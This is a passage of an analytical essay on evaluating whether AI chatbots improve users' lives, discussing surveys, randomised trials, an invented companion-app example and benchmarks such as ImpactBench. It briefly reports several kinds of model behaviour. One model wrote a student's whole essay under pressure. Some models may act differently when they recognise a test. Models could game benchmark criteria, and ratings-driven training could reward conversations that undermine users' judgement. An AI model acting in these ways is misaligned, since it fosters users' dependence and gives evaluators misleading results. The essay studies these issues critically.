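A chatbot can also help people do more while leaving them less able to do it alone. The best evidence on this so far comes from Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a survey of 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of the same people six months later. The survey covered their satisfaction with life, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves. According to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), just under 70 per cent said their lives were going well or very well, about the same as in the general public.

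Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary of the study in Chinese, reports that people who used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use did better on all four measures. The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge, at 0.36. How long or how often people used Claude had no clear connection with how they were doing. This fits Aylsworth and Castro's view that people should use technology deliberately. But the study shows only associations, because nobody assigned people to use Claude in a particular way, and people whose lives are in good order may do most things more deliberately.

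People's sense of their own capability was the only measure that changed significantly over the six months. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on average, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. A quarter of this group said some of their skills had got worse, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 and over. The skills they mentioned included programming, writing, close reading, memory and thinking for themselves.

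These figures do not show that AI made anyone less capable. The study had no comparison group of people who did not use AI, more than two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and many people in their early twenties lose some confidence when they start a job. People can also feel less capable without becoming so. For example, a programmer may write code as well as ever but think less of her work after watching Claude do the same task in seconds.

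Of those whom Anthropic interviewed about skills, 80 per cent also said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, but 69 per cent of the new skills depended on AI. A shopkeeper who can build a website only with Claude's help has a new capability in Sen and Nussbaum's sense, because she has a real opportunity that she lacked before. Norton would value this less, because the shopkeeper may not have learned anything about websites.

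### What the studies measured

Most of these researchers asked about mood, symptoms, loneliness or satisfaction. Some also included measures closer to what eudaemonists care about.

| Study | Mood, symptoms or social life | Closest to a eudaemonic measure | Result on that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Happiness, depression, anxiety | None | |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mood, loneliness, contact with others | Competence and autonomy | Unchanged after two weeks, higher two weeks later |
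| Luettgau and colleagues | Mood and general well-being | None separately | |
| Heinz and colleagues | Symptoms of mental illness | None | |
| Cachia and colleagues | Mood and loneliness | Flourishing and resilience | Slightly higher |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, contact with others, dependence | None | |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Mood and satisfaction with social life | Intellectual humility | No difference from the neutral chatbot |
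| Anthropic | Life satisfaction and relationships | Sense of capability, self-knowledge | Capability slightly lower after six months, without a comparison group |

AI had little lasting effect on ordinary users' moods in any of these trials. It may still affect their lives in other ways, since Zhao's and Ibrahim's results suggest that it can change how people get on with each other without changing how they feel. The trials were also short. None of the randomised ones in the table lasted longer than six weeks, excluding follow-up surveys. Someone can become lonelier in that time, but large changes in how good a friend they are or how well they write take longer.

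One trial came closer to Norton's concerns by asking people to think about their future work. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes how Soh and colleagues had people do career exercises for ten days, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. They ran the trial first with students and then with a larger national sample. Those who used GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans than those who wrote in the journal.

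This drop in commitment looks like a failure, because the exercises were supposed to lead towards a plan. Norton might have disagreed, because the earlier plan may have been what he called a pseudo-choice. A student who becomes less sure about law may have realised that it was her father's idea. Or she may have had a good plan and lost confidence in it because the chatbot kept raising alternatives. Researchers would see the same questionnaire results either way, so they would have to find out what she did next and whether it suited her.

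## How to judge a claim that a technology improves lives

A company can usually find some measure on which its product improves lives. Someone who wants to check the claim can ask six questions.

1. Which theory of well-being makes this an improvement?
2. How did anyone measure it?
3. What would people have done with the time otherwise?
4. How long did the benefit last?
5. Who gained, and who lost?
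6. Are people more or less able to run their own lives?

### Proxies for a good life

What to measure depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist needs to know how people feel, a desire theorist needs to know what they want, and a eudaemonist also needs to know what they do and how well they do it. A company can truthfully say that its product cheers people up and let customers assume that it improves the rest of their lives too.

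Many companies skip theories of well-being and measure engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, because their servers already record it. Engagement is a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for what one cares about. It works for some products, since someone who opens a running app every morning is probably running. But a man may spend more and more time on a dating app because he cannot find a partner.

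Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people treat them as targets, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a company notices that people who open its meditation app every day are calmer than people who don't, and pays its designers a bonus for daily openings. The designers add a red badge that disappears only when the user opens the app. Openings double, but many of the new ones last two seconds and involve no meditation.

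User ratings are also weak evidence that a technology improves lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could undermine their judgement. Training models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

Satisfaction can also rise because people expect less, as Jayamma did at the brick kiln. A lonely man who has talked to a chatbot for a year may be satisfied with his social life because he no longer expects anyone to visit. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while they spend less time with people they love or have fewer people to call when they are ill. Researchers should therefore ask about loneliness and also count visits.

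### Alternatives, novelty and people left out

A product can be better than nothing and still be a poor use of someone's time. Researchers who had first-year students try a supportive chatbot also asked some students to text each other, and that comparison made the chatbot look worse. Ruan and colleagues also want more trials in which one group uses no AI.

Short trials favour products that are enjoyable at first. People often like a new app for a fortnight because it is new, whereas someone who takes up the cello may be miserable for a month but glad ten years later that they started. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring the effect several times to see whether it shrinks.

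An average gain can hide losses. An average gain of 0.1 points could mean that one person in ten gained 2 points while the other nine each lost about 0.1. Surveys of users also miss effects on everyone else. For example, a navigation app may save drivers four minutes by sending them down a quiet street where children used to play, but a survey of drivers won't measure the children's loss.

### Whether people can still run their own lives

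Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is a stricter test than the one companies often use when they call a product empowering because people get more done with it. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask a chatbot to write to the council for her. If she sends a letter that does not express her view, she is disempowered in this sense, even though she saved an hour.

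Some users in the study had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, through 50 or more exchanges. Others sent messages it had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

On this definition, losing a skill is not always disempowering. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This seems right for most people, who only want to arrive. But the definition concerns what happens to people, not what they can do, so a eudaemonist would also ask about their capacities. A sailor who loved navigating by the stars and can no longer do it, for example, has lost something that GPS does not replace.

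### An invented companion app

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers randomly offer a companion app to 1,000 lonely adults and put another 1,000 on a waiting list. After eight weeks, 600 of those offered the app still use it and 400 have quit. The researchers survey everyone, including the people who quit, and score mood and sense of competence from 0 to 10.

| | Waiting list (1,000) | Still using the app (600) | Quit (400) | Everyone offered the app (1,000) |
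|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 6.10 | 6.60 | 5.80 | 6.28 |
| Hours a week with friends | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Sense of competence | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Want to keep the app | – | 480 | 0 | 480 |

The company compares its remaining users with people on the waiting list and announces that the app raises mood by 0.50 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, that is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The company also says that 80 per cent of users want to keep the app.

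This comparison is unfair because chance decided who was offered the app, but not who kept using it. If unhappier people were more likely to quit, leaving them out would raise the average even if the app did nothing. The researchers should compare everyone offered the app with everyone on the waiting list:

(600 × 6.60 + 400 × 5.80) ÷ 1,000 − 6.10 = 0.18

The effect is now 0.09 standard deviations, about a third of the company's figure, and only 48 per cent of the people who were offered the app want to keep it.

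Someone who expects to keep using the app may want to know what it did for those who kept using it. If it had no effect on those who quit, the whole gain came from the other 600, and their mood rose by 0.18 ÷ 0.6, or 0.30 points. By the same reasoning, they lost two hours a week with friends and 0.5 points of competence. The assumption about those who quit may be wrong, since a few weeks with a disappointing companion could leave someone feeling worse.

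Hedonists think friends and competence matter only if they affect how people feel, so they would say the app slightly improved these people's lives during the trial. But they would also count later feelings, which the trial ended too early to measure. A gain of 0.30 points for 8 weeks comes to 2.4 point-weeks. If neglected friendships then lowered mood by 0.1 points for 40 weeks, the loss would be 4.0 point-weeks, and the app would have done more harm than good.

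A simple desire theorist would say the app is good for the 480 people who want to keep it, at least if they want it more than the time with friends. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires would first show them what the trial found. If 180 of them then changed their minds, the app would be good for only 300 of the original 1,000. A eudaemonist might add that the app could have created the desire. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people who used relationship-seeking chatbots became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 percentage points, though the chatbots brought them no lasting benefit.

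A eudaemonist would probably say the app made life worse for the 600 who stayed, because they spent less time on their friendships and felt less capable. A slightly better mood does not make up for this. But the eudaemonist would also want to know what the friends used to do together and whether people's abilities had declined or only their confidence. The verdict could differ for a housebound man who had no friends to lose, especially if the conversations led him to start writing to his sister again.

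### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Trials take months, and developers often release new models before the results come out. So researchers have also built benchmarks, which are standard tests of the models themselves. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues put 1,229 questions to 28 models and scored the answers in seven areas of life, VanderWeele's six plus faith and spirituality. The benchmark comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and nonprofits and offers what it calls "values-based AI" (*New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*).

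A model gets three scores from 0 to 100 in each area. The objective score (*O*) is the share of factual questions it answers correctly, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The subjective score (*S*) is another AI model's average rating of its answers to open questions, such as how people can tell if they are isolating themselves too much. The tangential score (*T*) covers answers to questions from other areas. For example, advice about retirement savings counts towards the relationships score if it mentions talking to one's family.

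area score = ∛(*O* × *S* × *T*)

overall score = the seventh root of the seven area scores multiplied together

These are geometric means, so a low score reduces them more than it would an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, which gives a geometric mean of 43 and an ordinary average of 47. Its overall score was 72.

The AI judge rates open answers with 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. An answer gains 1 point for deepening the user's sense of purpose and a quarter of a point for being concise, and loses 100 for promoting harm. It also gains a point if it strongly encourages or persuades the user to make decisions in line with the area in question. Den Uyl and Rasmussen probably wouldn't reward this, because they think flourishing has to be self-directed.

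Hilliard and colleagues convert the total to a percentage by dividing it by 32.5, but their published positive weights add up to only 30.25, so an answer that earned every point would score about 93. They set the threshold for strong alignment at 90, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. On open questions, that threshold is close to the highest possible score.

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives results for 36 models in June 2026. The best scored 83 or 84. The average for faith has risen from 35 to 80 since 2025. Models have probably improved, but so large a rise suggests that the questions or the scoring changed too. Scores can also change when the test is supposed to stay the same. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the factual questions about character fell from 83 to 37 per cent. In the same period, the AI judge began to count many more of another model's answers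 as relevant to faith, and Gloo does not know why.

Gloo also runs a version based on a Christian view of the good life. GPT OSS 120B beat GPT-5 Mini 84 to 82 on the general version but lost 78 to 70 on the Christian one. So which model better supports flourishing depends on how one defines flourishing.

### ImpactBench

The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores single answers, but a model may give good advice at first and then give in when the user presses it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a project led from the MIT Media Lab, test conversations of up to six turns. They use 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including Hilliard's. Each metric describes one behaviour, which is desirable in 460 cases and undesirable in 349. They wrote three situations for each metric, made a teenage and an adult version of each, and tried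 them all on ten models:

809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations

An AI model plays the user and follows a plan designed to make the tested model fail. In one test, the user is a learner who cannot decide between a design course and a programming course, and presses the tested model to choose for her. Another AI model then reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred, in this case whether the tested model invited the learner to weigh the options herself.

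The ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 75.1 and 68.4 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, at 59.2 and 29.8 per cent. All ten did badly on learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3 per cent of tests. For example, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for her own ideas, but when she pressed, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations.

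The scoring is fairly consistent. When the AI judge rated 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5 per cent of them. It also agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

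The reported kappa is 0.667, which is what the formula gives if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. That is good but not excellent, and it is weak evidence about the whole benchmark because several experts rated the same conversations for only four of the 809 metrics. On those four, two experts agreed 44 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether a model had helped someone learn step by step, which is one of the things a eudaemonist would most want to know.

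Experts also assessed whether the sample conversations were a proper test of the metrics. They said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and said no in three. One group of metrics measured whether models intrude on people's planning, and no model avoided the undesirable behaviour even once. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suspect that the scoring rules may partly explain this result.

The rankings depend on how the researchers combine the metrics. GPT-5.6 Luna comes second at avoiding undesirable behaviour if every conversation counts equally, but Claude Sonnet 5 ranks above it if every source benchmark counts equally. The results for each area are therefore more useful than the overall ranking, especially to a parent who mainly wants to know whether a model will do a child's homework.

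### From simulated talk to real lives

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact" rather than the impact itself. A model passes the test about choosing courses if it invites the learner to weigh her options, even if a real learner would ignore it and copy her friend's choice. A blunt recommendation would fail, though it might be what someone needs after months of indecision.

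They also suggest that developers could use such criteria in training. That could improve the models but would make the scores less informative. A model might learn to end every answer by asking what matters most to the user, which would raise its score much as the red badge raised openings of the meditation app.

The simulated users try to make the models fail, so the failure rates do not measure how often models behave badly in ordinary use. The models may also have recognised some conversations as tests and behaved differently.

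The best evidence that tests without real users can mislead comes from a study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some had help from one of three AI models. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on exam-style questions about the same topics than people did with the models' help. The exam results were also largely unrelated to how well people did, so they could not be used to tell which model would help most.

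The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users. The models did better with these than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. One likely reason is that real people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as the researchers found when they read 30 of the real conversations (Nature Asia, 2026).

Two studies of AI agents in tasks such as customer service also found that simulated users are poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too generous in their ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. ImpactBench's simulated users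 are pushy by design, so they may instead make models look worse than they are.

Better simulators may help. *ChatBench* presents a dataset that includes 7,336 conversations between people and AI models, and reports that training a simulator on some of them made it better at predicting how people would do on new questions. But the simulator was predicting whether people would correctly answer questions in subjects such as maths and physics. Simulating whether someone becomes a better friend or a more independent student over a year is much harder.

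Hilliard and colleagues accept that only a study over time could show whether people flourish because of a model's advice. Researchers could randomly assign people to a model that scores well on the benchmark or one that scores badly, and compare their friendships, skills and mood a year later. If the two groups did equally well, the benchmark would be a poor guide for users, even if its scoring were reliable.

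### Return on flourishing

Even a product that helps its users may not be worth its cost. In August 2026, Ruan and colleagues proposed judging AI projects by their "return on flourishing":

RoF = Δ*F* ÷ *C*

Here *C* is the resources invested and Δ*F* is the change in flourishing. Flourishing is a weighted average of six areas: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Ruan and colleagues would measure these with questionnaires and, because questionnaires are slow and expensive, also with records that organisations already keep. They warn that such records need interpreting. Sickness absence, for example, may rise because people are more ill or because they have better access to care.

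They define Δ*F* as flourishing afterwards minus flourishing before. Like the figures on social prescribing, this is flawed because people's lives may change for other reasons. Elsewhere they say the comparison should be with what would have happened otherwise, and the formula would be better if it used that comparison. A ratio of benefit to cost can also favour small, cheap projects. A leaflet that raises flourishing by 0.01 points for £1 has twice the return of a course that raises it by 0.5 points for £100, but most people would gain far more from the course.

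Ruan and colleagues therefore add rules under which an organisation should normally go ahead only if the return is positive, no area falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under other reasonable weights and measures, and no feasible alternative does better. They imagine a company that uses AI to change 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers have less autonomy and find less meaning in their work. Under the rules, the company would have to redesign the jobs before going further, for instance by giving workers a say in how they use the system.

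The rules are more useful than the ratio because they stop a large gain in one area from hiding a serious loss in another. But nobody has yet tested the proposal in a real organisation. The six areas also leave gaps, since none is specifically about competence and character appears mainly as "moral orientation" within spiritual well-being.

The rules also leave the hardest judgements to whoever sets the thresholds. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial had agreed beforehand that people offered the companion app should still spend at least six hours a week with friends. The app would fail, because participants offered it averaged 5.8 hours, but it would pass if the company had set the threshold at five. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the thresholds, and in this case those people should include the friends.
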